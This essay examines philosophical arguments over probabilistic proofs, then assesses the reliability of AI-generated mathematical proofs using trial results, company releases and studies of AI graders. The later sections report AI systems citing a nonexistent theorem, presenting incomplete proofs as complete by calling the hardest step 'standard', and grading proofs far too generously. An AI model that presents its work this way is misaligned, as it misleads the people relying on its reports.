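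Don Fallis has argued since 1997 that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to refuse probabilistic proofs. An epistemic reason is one that concerns reaching true beliefs or avoiding false ones. Mathematicians may have other reasons, such as taste or the conditions of research grants. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a message to a mailing list, Fallis concluded that results confirmed by such proofs ought to appear in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

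### Fallis's argument, step by step

In *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, Fallis (2002) treats mathematicians' refusal of probabilistic proofs as a choice about how to pursue a goal, and looks for a goal that would explain it.

1. Mathematicians use deductive proofs, and never probabilistic ones, to establish that a claim is true.
2. They have a good epistemic reason for this only if deductive proofs serve some aim, concerning truth or knowledge, that probabilistic proofs do not.
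3. For each aim that anyone has proposed, either some probabilistic proofs serve it at least as well as some deductive proofs that mathematicians accept, or nobody can say why the aim should matter.
4. So none of the aims proposed so far gives a good reason for the refusal.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which compares randomized tests with the proofs that mathematicians actually accept, which are often far from ideal. Easwaran, who defends the refusal, agrees that the proof of the classification of the finite simple groups almost certainly contains invalid steps. Mathematicians also cite "folk theorems" that have no complete published proof. Nobody could put the chance of a mistake in the classification proof below one in a billion, but fifteen rounds of Miller–Rabin bring the error bound that low. Any required level of certainty would therefore either exclude some accepted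 proofs or admit some randomized tests.

Fallis's main example compares Rabin's test with trial division, which counts as a deductive proof of primality however long it takes. For a large number, trial division needs far more calculations than Rabin's test, so Fallis infers that it is more likely to contain a mistake.

The number of calculations is not the best measure, because most slips would not change the result. To test 221, one divides by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and only the division by 13 reveals a factor. A slip in that division produces the verdict "prime", even if the other five are correct. In the randomized test, nearly every base is a witness that 221 is composite, so someone who botches one round in ten still has about nine others that show it is composite. Fallis's conclusion therefore holds, but mainly because the rounds are redundant.

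The AKS test, which appeared in the same year as Fallis's article, does not show that reliability explains why mathematicians refuse probabilistic proofs. Mathematicians would still accept trial division as a proof even if a fast deterministic test turned out to be more reliable than any randomized one.

### Other aims that might explain the refusal

Perhaps mathematicians want conditional certainty, meaning that a proof's conclusion must be true if nobody has made a mistake. Deductive proofs provide this, but Miller–Rabin can give a wrong answer even when run flawlessly. Fallis answers that proofs with gaps don't provide it either, because the author has left out steps on which the guarantee depends. One could reply that a gap is a mistake only if the next line doesn't follow from the previous ones. But Easwaran points out that, by this standard, a "proof" that jumped straight from the axioms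 to the theorem would also provide conditional certainty.

A related proposal is that proofs give knowledge independent of experience. But long calculations depend on paper and computers keeping their contents intact, and if this reliance on experience doesn't disqualify them, it should not disqualify the Miller–Rabin primality test.

Mathematicians might also aim to find errors eventually, even if some get through at first. A doubter can reread a suspect proof, but a finished Miller–Rabin run leaves only a list of bases that were not witnesses. Fallis replies that when two groups of topologists announced contradictory results, careful study of both proofs failed to find the mistake, and that Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four colour theorem stood for eleven years. Someone who doubts a verdict of "prime" can draw more bases, and if the number is composite, a witness will very probably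 turn up at once.

Fallis also considers whether mathematicians refuse probabilistic proofs because they want understanding or because they need secure premises for later work. He thinks neither reason explains the refusal, since mathematicians accept proofs by trial division, which give little understanding, and long deductive proofs, which are not fully secure.

Mathematicians' refusal of probabilistic proofs is exactly what we would expect if they valued deductive proof for its own sake, or especially disliked being wrong through bad luck. Fallis finds these explanations unsatisfying, since it is unclear why anyone should avoid one source of error if doing so raises the total risk of error. Mathematicians might also want methods that work in every field, while most reliable randomized methods handle only simple combinatorial facts such as primality. But this would not explain why they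 refuse the methods where they do work.

Fallis (2002), in *Response to “What is the Goal of Proof?”*, grants that proof is usually the better tool. Descartes needed a result about tangents to explain how a lens bends light, and building a mechanical device to confirm that result would have been harder and more prone to error than proving it. Fallis denies only that proof is always better, and gives the choice of primes for encryption as an exception.

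This concession suggests a defence that Fallis dismisses rather quickly. A simple rule, "deductive proofs only", might serve mathematics better than judging every case separately, even if it occasionally gives a worse result. Fallis objects that mathematicians could write in an exception for reliable tests, since they are under little time pressure. But journals would then have to decide how many rounds are enough, which random generators to trust and whose runs to believe, all for a handful of results. As long as probabilistic proofs of interesting theorems are rare, mathematics loses little by keeping the simple rule. Doron Zeilberger, Reuben Hersh and Gregory Chaitin, whom Fallis cites, think the loss is substantial, because some truths have no deductive proof short enough for any person or computer to produce.

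### Easwaran's reply: an acceptable proof is transferable

Easwaran grants all of Fallis's rebuttals for the sake of argument and proposes an aim that Fallis missed. At a meeting in 2005, Michael Rabin called probabilistic proofs "non-transferable" without saying exactly what he meant. Easwaran defines a proof as transferable if considering its steps is enough to convince a relevant expert of the conclusion. The expert does not need to know how the author found the steps, or whether the author is honest or competent.

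In a community, transferability lets mathematicians learn from colleagues whose judgement they do not trust, and it keeps the evidence open to inspection if standards of rigour later change. A mathematician working alone would have no use for it. *Deductive proofs*, a blog post about Easwaran's article, gives the example of Edward Nelson, who announced a proof that the standard axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent. Other mathematicians went through the argument themselves, so they did not have to weigh Nelson's reputation against the case that arithmetic is consistent. Terence Tao soon found the flaw, and Nelson withdrew the claim.

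Easwaran added in a comment on the post that mathematicians learn a great deal by testimony. Transferability only ensures that testimony is not essential for any result they accept. Long proofs can meet this standard, and so can proofs with gaps that experts know how to fill. Easwaran considers computer proofs borderline because a reader can inspect the program and repeat the calculation but cannot follow every step in her head. Journals have also treated such proofs as borderline.

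The first probabilistic proof that Fallis discussed, in 1997, plainly fails the standard. The question was whether a network of one-way links has a route that visits every point exactly once. An experimenter makes DNA strands that represent the points and links, mixes many copies so that they join into longer strands, and filters out every strand that does not contain each point exactly once. Any strand that remains gives a route, and if none remains, there is very probably no route. A reader has to believe that the experiment took place as described, and the chemical reactions in the test tube include no inferences to check.

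### Reporting only the bases that passed

A report of a primality test looks more like a proof, because the author can print the bases and the calculations. Suppose an author writes that 221 passed the Miller–Rabin test with bases 21, 47, 174 and 200. Every calculation is correct, and any reader can repeat it. If the author had drawn the bases at random, the chance of four passes would have been (4/218)⁴, or about one in nine million. But 221 is composite (13 × 17), and these are the only four of the 218 available bases with which it passes. An author who tried all 218 and reported only the passes would print the same list.

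Larger composites give an author more bases to choose from. The number 12,403 = 79 × 157 passes with about a quarter of all bases, so an author can collect a hundred of them in about 400 tries. If the bases were random, a hundred passes would have a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. But if a reader suspects that one author in a thousand would pick the bases to suit a composite number, the chance of seeing such a report about a composite is at least 1/1,000. By Bayes' theorem, the report can then multiply the odds on "prime" by at most 1,000, and a longer list of bases would not raise that limit. The author knows how she drew the bases, so she can rely on the full strength of the test, but the reader's confidence is limited by his trust in her.

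A fixed public list of bases, such as successive blocks of the digits of π, would prevent this, but the author could then choose a composite number that passes with every base on the list, as Arnault did for a list of small primes. Easwaran allows that a fixed list may work if a theorem depends on one particular number being prime. But if any prime in some large set would do, the author can search the set for a composite that happens to pass. Easwaran concludes that authors have to draw fresh bases each time, perhaps from the nanoseconds between keystrokes, and that readers have to trust that they did.

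A stronger alternative, which Easwaran does not discuss, is to compute the bases from the number itself with a hash function, as Micali's short certificates do with the verifier's queries. Readers could recompute the bases, and an author would have to try about 2¹²⁸ composites, even choosing those most likely to pass, to find one that passed 64 rounds. This would remove the need to trust the author, but the argument would rely on the unproved assumption that the hash function's output is unrelated to which bases a composite passes, so part of the evidence would be heuristic.

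### Jackson's answer: let readers draw their own bases

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, objects that Easwaran's standard is too strict even for ordinary proofs. If a paper uses the fact that 3/10 < 4/13, one reader will cross-multiply and compare 39 with 40, while another will convert to decimals and compare 0.307… with 0.3. These are different arguments, and neither is on the page. Proof sketches leave larger gaps, which readers fill in different ways. So transferability cannot require every reader to follow exactly the same steps.

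A weaker standard would require only that readers become convinced by thinking about what the author wrote. It would still exclude randomized tests, since a reader has to run them. Jackson replies that this standard assumes what Easwaran needs to show, because it allows readers to complete an argument by deduction but not by random trials.

Under Jackson's protocol, an author would state that a number is prime and that readers can verify this by running Miller–Rabin for as many rounds as their own priors and standards require. Jackson's example is 2^6,972,593 − 1, which has about two million digits. The author may mention having run 100 rounds, and may even list the bases, but this is only a historical remark, like "I first proved Lemma 4 in a different way", and nobody has to rely on it.

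The protocol rules out cherry-picked bases. Easwaran had considered a similar proposal and answered that it transfers something, but not the same proof, since each reader generates a different series of steps. The author gives the reader a way of getting evidence. With primality tests this makes little practical difference, because a rerun on a number of cryptographic size takes a fraction of a second. It matters more when a run takes months of computing or requires a laboratory. Most readers would then believe the author's report, as they do with experiments in physics.

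Easwaran accepts that the sciences manage well with reproducible results, but leaves open whether mathematics should settle for them too. Requiring transferability slightly improves the quality of accepted results, while allowing reproducible ones could greatly increase the number of accepted results.

In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* (2013, reprinted from a 2011 chapter), Fallis concedes that his earlier articles considered only the aims of individuals. He now agrees that the community's aims are critical to understanding how mathematicians choose their methods, but he argues that the community aims served by transferability do not explain a complete refusal. Easwaran's remark about quality and quantity supports this conclusion, since a benefit that one could reasonably trade for something else does not justify an absolute ban.

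### Accepted proofs that need repair

In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, D'Alessandro finds another problem with Easwaran's standard. Mathematicians accept some proofs that are broken but fixable, which contain serious errors that experts could correct with existing methods. An expert cannot be convinced by such a proof and her background knowledge alone, because she must first notice the errors and work out how to repair them. So some accepted proofs are not transferable.

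Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture is one of D'Alessandro's examples. His papers gave an outline, and the groups that worked out the details found incorrect statements as well as gaps. They could correct all of them with Perelman's own methods, and he received the credit for the theorem. Another example is the classification of the finite simple groups, which group theorists call a theorem while they are still repairing its proof.

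Referees also show this tolerance. In a survey of journal editors, about half thought that referees should check some of a paper's arguments in detail but not necessarily all. Line Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found that they usually ask whether each intermediate result seems reasonable, and check line by line only the parts that look surprising or suspicious. Stricter checking would make publication slower, and at several leading journals the median time from submission to acceptance was already over a year and a half in 2020.

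D'Alessandro therefore replaces transferability with two weaker requirements. An acceptable proof must be corrigible, meaning correct in outline and repairable by the community. A calculus student's muddled memory of a textbook proof fails this requirement because the student has no workable plan, even though any teacher could turn it into a correct proof. The proof must also be evaluable, meaning that a competent reader could in principle check every step, even if some steps are wrong.

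D'Alessandro thinks probabilistic proofs still fail the second requirement, because no reader can check that the author drew the bases at random. This position keeps what Easwaran said about random choices and drops the part of Easwaran's view that excluded Perelman. But it does not answer Jackson, whose protocol includes no claim about the author's bases for a reader to check.

*Mathematical Justification without Proof* (De Toffoli 2025) defends a similar position about belief. A flawed argument can justify a mathematician's belief in a theorem, but only if it is presented as a proof and the mathematician thinks it is correct. A run of the Miller–Rabin primality test would not qualify, because nobody presents it as a deductive proof.

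### The lottery argument

Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner. A ticket holder can be 99.9999 percent sure that her ticket will lose, but most philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw. Philosophers widely use this verdict to test theories of knowledge, and think a theory that grants such knowledge needs repair (Ebert et al., 2018). The verdict is puzzling because people seem to know things on weaker evidence. Someone who reads the winning number in a newspaper knows that her ticket has lost, although newspapers probably misprint numbers more often than once in a million.

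Hamami argues that anyone who grants knowledge from a probabilistic proof must also grant knowledge about lotteries. Suppose a programmer runs forty rounds of Miller–Rabin on a large number n and thereby knows that n is prime. She also knows the theorem that a prime has no witnesses, so she can deduce that a base she has not tried, say 1,000,003, is not a witness. If we treat the choice of the next base as a lottery in which the witnesses are the winning tickets, she would know from earlier draws alone, before the next draw, that ticket 1,000,003 is a loser.

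Hamami gives two familiar reasons for denying that people know a lottery ticket will lose. They are reluctant to say so flatly before the draw, and it would be odd to keep a ticket that one knew to be worthless. Both reasons still apply when there is probably no winner. In an example from Keith DeRose, a billionaire gives out a million tickets and draws one of 100 million numbers. The chance that anyone wins is only 1 percent, but a ticket holder still doesn't seem to know that she has lost.

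### How a defender of probabilistic proofs can reply

One reply is to accept the conclusion and say that people can know that a lottery ticket will lose. Hamami knows of only two epistemologists who have taken this view, Carolyn Morillo and Baron Reed. The view is awkward because someone who knew of each ticket in an ordinary lottery that it would lose could infer that no ticket will win, which she knows is false.

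That difficulty doesn't arise for Miller–Rabin. Either none of the bases is a witness or at least three quarters are, so the claim that every base is a non-witness is exactly as probable as the claim that n is prime. Combining the separate beliefs therefore adds no risk. Even in DeRose's lottery, combining the beliefs raises the chance of error from one in 100 million to one in a hundred.

A second difference is what philosophers call tracking. The ticket holder would have the same evidence if her ticket were going to win, but if n were composite, the test would almost certainly have found a witness. Easwaran makes this point, and Paseau uses it to separate the best mathematical evidence from lottery cases. Hamami accepts the point for the claim that n is prime but not for claims about individual bases. If 1,000,003 were a witness and the run had missed every witness, the programmer would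 still believe that 1,000,003 was not a witness.

But this reply assumes that the unlucky run occurred. If 1,000,003 were a witness, n would be composite, and the probability that forty random bases would all fail to reveal this is at most 4⁻⁴⁰, so her belief about the base tracks the truth as well as her belief about n does.

Hamami also draws on two explanations of why lottery evidence falls short. One, from Sharon Ryan, is that the ticket holder has evidence against believing her ticket will lose, because she knows that some ticket may win. Similarly, a programmer knows before running a test that it will sometimes give the wrong answer. But mathematicians also know that some refereed proofs are wrong, so this explanation would cast doubt on much deductive knowledge too.

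Martin Smith's explanation is that a winning ticket would be unlikely but not abnormal, and nobody would need to explain it. Hamami says the same about a composite that passes the test. This is convincing for two rounds, which a well-chosen composite passes one time in sixteen, but much less so for forty. If a number that had passed forty rounds turned out to be composite, programmers would look for a bug. Even if bugs let a composite through only once in a billion runs, a bug would be about 10¹⁵ times as likely as bad luck.

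The defender can also drop the claim that a test gives knowledge that n is prime. If Hamami is right, someone who relies on the test doesn't know that n is prime, but she may still rationally accept or justifiably believe it, and she knows that n is very probably prime. This may be enough for Fallis's purposes. If journals accept proofs that are more likely to be wrong than a randomized test, the defender can ask why a theorem must be known in this strict sense before a journal publishes it.

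### Paseau on knowledge without proof

In *Deductive Theories and Non-Deductive Knowledge*, Paseau takes the bolder position that people can know mathematical statements that nobody has proved. He calls this view Revisionism and the usual denial of it Traditionalism. His examples include Goldbach's conjecture and the primality of numbers that have passed randomized tests. He argues that the evidence in such cases is so strong and varied that similar evidence would certainly be enough for knowledge of a claim about the physical world.

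In one argument, Paseau examines the leading theories of knowledge. Some do not apply to mathematics, such as the theory that a known fact must cause the belief in it, since numbers cause nothing. The others allow knowledge without proof. For example, several philosophers require that the person could not easily have been wrong. Someone who believes that every three-digit number equals the sum of the cubes of its digits will correctly believe that 153 = 1³ + 5³ + 3³, but only by luck. A belief based on a well-run primality test meets the requirement. Paseau found no widely supported theory that allows deductive knowledge of mathematics but excludes every other kind.

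Paseau admits that this argument is not decisive. Philosophers developed many of these theories with everyday and scientific knowledge in mind, so the theories may fail to single out deductive proof only because philosophers were not looking for what is special about mathematics. Paseau also accepts that, as lotteries show, extremely strong justification is not always enough for knowledge.

Traditionalists often say that only proof gives the highest form of evidence. Paseau replies that mathematicians seldom have the certainty this suggests. Suppose a reader is 90 percent confident of an argument's premises and has a 1 percent chance of missing an error in any ten minutes of reading. After two hours, she should be only about 80 percent confident of the conclusion, if the argument is her only evidence for it. Even if proof is the best route to knowledge, there may be others. Seeing someone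 at a wedding is the best way to know she was there, but we can also know it from several independent witnesses.

Axioms provide a further argument for accepting evidence other than proof. In the 1920s, set theorists added the axiom of replacement largely because it let them prove results they wanted and could not prove without it. If they knew that it was true, they knew it partly from its consequences, much as physicists know a law of nature. A traditionalist who answers that axioms are a special case, since a proof has to start somewhere, has already given up the claim that all mathematical knowledge comes from proof.

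Mathematicians use "known" to mean "proved". Paseau suggests that they may be using the word in a narrower sense, to mean knowledge based on proof. If so, much of the disagreement is about words, and the substantive question is what mathematicians may do with a claim they have very strong reason to believe but have not proved.

### Which arguments apply to evidence without random choices

Fallis's comparison with long proofs depends on knowing the chance of error, and only randomized procedures have a proven figure for it. The comparison does not directly support accepting Goldbach's conjecture on heuristic evidence, because nobody can calculate how often such evidence misleads.

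Easwaran's transferability objection applies to any evidence that depends on an event the reader did not witness, whether that is a random draw, an experiment or somebody's word. It does not apply to the heuristic argument for Goldbach's conjecture, because an expert can follow every step from the density of the primes to the expected number of sums and can see where the unproved assumption comes in. If mathematicians are right not to count this argument as a proof, they must have a reason other than transferability.

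Hamami's argument is even narrower, because it works only if the procedure's answer implies something about the outcome of its own random draws, as "n is prime" does about the bases it draws. Smith's idea might apply more widely, but it could favour heuristic evidence. If Gowers is right that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason, a failure of Goldbach's conjecture at some enormous number would call for an explanation, and the evidence for the conjecture would pass Smith's test.

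Paseau's arguments, and the traditionalist claim that only proof is good enough, concern every kind of nondeductive evidence.

An unread proof from an AI system differs from a randomized test because the finished proof does not depend on any random choices the system may have made while searching for it. If the company publishes the proof, an expert can in principle check every step, so the proof is evaluable in D'Alessandro's sense, and transferable in Easwaran's if it is correct and clear enough. Until someone checks it, people who believe the theorem are relying on testimony, and how strongly they should believe it depends on how often that source has been right. If the company announces the theorem but withholds the proof, readers can rely only on the company's testimony.

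## What does an AI system's track record say about its next proof?

An AI system's track record is evidence that its unread proofs are correct, but it guarantees much less than the error bound of a randomized test does. The records available in 2026 were also short, and some covered only results that a company had chosen to publish.

### Why a track record guarantees less than an error bound

The Miller–Rabin bound holds for every composite number, while a track record gives only an average over past cases. Suppose a system has made 1,000 claims. All 940 easy ones were correct, but only 10 of the 60 hard ones were. Its record is 95 percent, but its hard claims are wrong five times out of six.

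The next proof also belongs to many classes at once. It may come from a particular model, concern number theory, run to 60 pages and lack a Lean version, and each of these classes may have a different past error rate. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. A proved error bound avoids it because the same bound holds for every input.

Repeating a check is also less useful with a language model than with the Miller–Rabin test. Each extra Miller–Rabin round lowers the bound on the error probability for every number, but a language model may accept the same false proof every time it checks it.

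### The First Proof trials

The best evidence on research-level proofs comes from First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions in *First Proof*, all from their own research. They had already found proofs of about five pages or less, which they kept encrypted until 13 February. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system. The organizers did not call this a benchmark because ten questions were too few and they had no grading scheme.

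The First Proof organizers never graded the answers, so there is no official count of how many were correct. OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its model's ten attempts were very likely correct. It had also thought the answer to problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind within a week, after the organizers' commentary and outside analysis. Staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they had picked the best of several attempts, so the five likely successes partly reflect human judgment.

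The second trial, in June, was much stricter. The organizers ran four systems themselves, without human help, and recruited 30 specialists to referee the anonymized answers (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Three of the systems were harnesses, meaning software that calls a language model many times to plan, write and check a proof. Of 39 submissions, 17 passed. A submission could pass with errors if a specialist could fix them without a further review.

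A third trial in October tested five systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that referees scored each answer from −1 to 1 and that an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct. A wrong answer could lose points, while a blank scored zero.

| Trial | System | Problems solved, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI's internal model | at least 5, by OpenAI's estimate |
| June | ProofCouncil | 6 |
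| June | UCLA Moonshot | 5 |
| June | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | Princeton Momus | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October | MerLean | 4 |
| October | Siege | 3 |
| October | Humanize | 0 |

Technical faults lowered two of the June scores. ProofCouncil produced nothing on one problem because it repeatedly timed out (*ProofCouncil*, 2026), and similar faults disrupted several of Momus's runs.

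The table counts solved problems, but a reader assessing a proof wants to know how often a system's submitted proofs are correct. The two rates differ for Siege, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records that Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems. Three of its five submissions were correct, so it solved 30 percent of the problems, but 60 percent of its submitted proofs were right. Humanize, the only system built on a model that anyone can download, made major errors in every submission, according to First Proof (2026).

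Ten problems is also a small sample, so a score of seven is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. ProofCouncil's June score was also for a system built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, but by October ProofCouncil was using GPT-6 Astra.

Success depended heavily on the problem. In June all four systems solved a question in combinatorial topology, but none solved a question in metric geometry. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave it 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, chosen for interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. It solved 3 percent, and the other four models tested solved none.

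The failed proofs in the June trial were often hard to recognize. At least four of the 22 were openly partial, but others looked complete. One GPT-5.5 Pro submission quoted a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper that does not contain it. Another treated a result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere, an error the organizers thought a non-specialist would struggle to notice. The referees often found proofs that worked out routine steps meticulously but skipped the hardest step as "standard". A reader who checked only a few lines of such a proof would mostly see correct mathematics.

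### The ten results of August 2026

On 1 August OpenAI published solutions or major advances on ten long-standing problems, each with a Lean certificate. They included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture that certain groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls the ten "a selection". The same day, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had tried without success (Willison 2026).

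*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews 18 assessments of the ten chapters. No confirmed error in a main result remained, but the assessments varied in depth, and three chapters had only one assessment each. The weakest case was Chapter 8, on the largest possible volume of a certain type of convex body. One reviewer found several of its analytic steps too compressed to check and asked for a major revision.

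A reviewer mistakenly reported an error in Chapter 6 because the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The objection was reasonable given the altered formula. Counts of reported errors can therefore be too high as well as too low.

Later research supports some of the results independently of any review. Z. Song proved a stronger version of the theorem in Chapter 7, on how hard it is to find the nearest point of a lattice. If the definitions match, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's. S. Zhou, with help from an AI model, found a different counterexample to Connes's conjecture. This confirms that the conjecture is false, but not OpenAI's further claim of an infinite family of counterexamples.

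Sienicki and Sienicki organized the review project and contributed to it, so they were not independent of the record they assessed. Even ten correct results out of ten would be only modest evidence of general reliability, since a source that is wrong a quarter of the time gets ten in a row right about once in 18 tries. The company also chose these ten itself, and its model had formalized all of them, so they are a poor guide to errors in a large release of mostly unformalized papers.

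### The errors found so far in the October release

The release of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and this time OpenAI disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 percent. Only 42 percent of the problems came with complete Lean certificates, which left about 216 without one.

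By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Voss (2026) reported in *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* that the three withdrawals came within 24 hours and all stemmed from a sign error in one manuscript that the other two relied on.

In a later count, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard found 38 cases in the release where a paper and its Lean code did not match, as Cole (2026) reported on 4 December in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*. Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich found similar mismatches in work from OpenAI and the company Axiom Math, and in 29 other AI-assisted proofs. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow also differs from the written one. A mismatch does not make a theorem false, since the code may prove the right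 statement by another route. The 38 cases may also overlap with the 17 withdrawals and repairs, so adding the two figures could count some cases twice.

The three withdrawals amount to 0.4 percent of the 722 manuscripts, and all 17 corrections amount to 2.4 percent. These figures are only lower bounds on the error rate, because manuscripts that nobody has read carefully may contain undiscovered errors. If specialists had fully checked only 30 manuscripts in those four days, three faulty ones would mean an error rate of 10 percent among those checked.

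In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that releases on this scale guarantee that human attention will fall behind the number of papers. In their view, a theorem becomes credible because people read, criticize and use it, and posting a manuscript does not start that process. A year without objections is good evidence for a result if a hundred people have used it, but almost no evidence if nobody has opened the paper.

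A random sample would give an estimate of the error rate instead of only a minimum. Someone could pick 60 of the 722 manuscripts at random and pay specialists to check each one fully. If 5 percent of all the manuscripts were seriously wrong, the sample would include at least one of them with a probability of about 95 percent. If the specialists found no serious errors in the sample, that would therefore suggest an error rate below 5 percent, as long as they rarely missed anything.

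### Why a low success rate makes published proofs less reliable

The number of failed attempts matters because some failures produce a convincing false proof. The figures in this example are invented and are not an estimate for the October release. Suppose a company tries 4,000 problems and gets correct proofs of 340. Of the other 3,660 attempts, 1 percent, or about 37, produce a convincing false proof. If the company publishes all 377 proofs, about 10 percent of them will be false.

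The share of false proofs among those published depends on both rates.

| Attempts that give a correct proof | False share if 0.1% of failures look convincing | If 1% do | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 8.5% | 1% | 10% | 35% |
| 3% | 3% | 24% | 62% |

The top and bottom rows use GPT-6 Astra's success rates on the October First Proof problems and on the Erdős problems. (Adamczewski and Bloom's trial required Lean proofs, which would have filtered out most false ones.) If 1 percent of failures looked convincing in both settings, a published proof would be about 57 times as likely to be false on the Erdős problems. A good record on moderately hard problems can therefore be misleading when a company moves to famous ones, even if the system is no more prone to convincing mistakes than before.

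The calculation also shows why a company should report its failures. Without the number of attempts, readers cannot tell which row of the table applies. Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced successes as "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI's October release included the number of attempts, but the share of failures that look convincing is still unknown.

### How much AI graders help

Specialists cannot read everything, so companies and researchers use AI models to check proofs. In an early test, reported in *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), two models graded AI solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and inflated the scores by a factor of up to 20. Later models did much better. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues collected human verdicts on about 5,000 AI-written proofs, mostly of competition problems. The best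 model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged about 85 percent of proofs correctly, compared with about 90 percent for a human judge.

Accuracy on competition problems may not carry over to research. For example, the graders in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) receive a correct reference solution along with the proof, but no reference solution exists for an open problem.

The evidence from research mathematics is thinner. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, including one of the author's own, and all five were real. This suggests that the AI raises few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed. It also suggests that roughly a tenth or more of those human-written papers contained an error. An AI-written collection with a similar share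 of flawed papers would therefore not be unusually bad, if the errors were equally easy to repair.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a checker passes 95 percent of true proofs and 10 percent of false ones. By Bayes' theorem, a pass multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. In the example with 340 true proofs and 37 false ones, about 323 true and 4 false proofs would pass, so the false share would fall from 10 percent of all the proofs to about 1 percent of those that pass.

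If three checks are independent, three passes multiply the odds that a proof is correct by 9.5³, or about 857. If the checks are fully correlated, so that they always give the same verdict, three passes multiply the odds by only 9.5. An average false-pass rate of 10 percent is compatible with either case. Repeating the check helps if each false proof has a one in ten chance of passing on any run, but not if the same tenth of false proofs passes every time.

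Real checkers are probably somewhere in between, and even a small share of correlated errors limits how much repeated checking can help. If 1 percent of false proofs fool the checker every time, no number of passes can multiply the odds that a proof is correct by more than 100, and three passes multiply them by about 80.

Some systems check each proof many times. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system in which a single model checks each proof 64 times. The system accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks return a readable score and all of those give full marks. If the checks were independent with the rates above, the chance of accepting a false proof would be at most 10⁻⁶⁰, which is implausibly low, and a true proof would have less than a 5 percent chance of acceptance. A rule this strict is useful only if the model gives nearly the same verdict on a proof each time. It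 rejects proofs on which the model's verdicts vary, but it can still accept a false proof if the model misses the mistake in every check.

The data in *The Open Proof Corpus* suggest the same. A majority vote over five runs raised Gemini's accuracy only from about 85 to 88 percent. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every proof, the vote would have raised accuracy to about 97 percent.

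### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several models should help, but only as far as their mistakes differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, well above chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies built them.

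In the June First Proof results, the UCLA harness, which ran on GPT-5.5 Pro, passed exactly the same five problems as GPT-5.5 Pro on its own. That alone proves little, since different systems tend to find the same problems hard. But on the third problem, about the probability that a weighted sum of random bits reaches its mean, both relied on the same two kinds of lemma and credited them to papers that do not contain them. Abouzaid and colleagues report that referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas. A slightly weaker form of the corresponding lemma in GPT-5.5 Pro's version would settle an open conjecture. A checker built on the same model might well have accepted both lemmas.

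ProofCouncil passed this problem with a partial answer that the referees considered correct and new. Like the UCLA harness, it ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, but it also consulted models from Google and Anthropic. The UCLA harness spent $637 on the problem and ProofCouncil spent $712, so money does not explain the difference in results. The two harnesses also worked in different ways, so this one case cannot show that the extra models made the difference.

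A panel may also contain fewer independent opinions than its records suggest. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a proof search in which models from three companies voted on each attempt. In one round, two of them found real flaws in a false proof. The third never gave an opinion because its connection failed, but the software recorded the failure as a rejection, so the stored result looked unanimous. Here the error favored rejecting a false proof, but anyone using such records to measure how often the models agree would get too high a figure.

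### Can reliability alone justify believing a theorem?

Even if these problems were solved and a system had a long, well-measured record of correct proofs, some mathematicians and philosophers would still object to believing its next theorem on that basis.

Buzzard objects that a language model writes what is plausible, not what it believes. A mathematician who announces a theorem normally believes it and will be embarrassed if it is false. A model can cite a theorem because one like it ought to exist, as seems to have happened with the nonexistent theorem in the June trial. People also put less of their reputation at risk than usual. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the correctness of its August results, but each of the October papers names only "OpenAI" as its author, which Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) calls highly unusual in mathematics.

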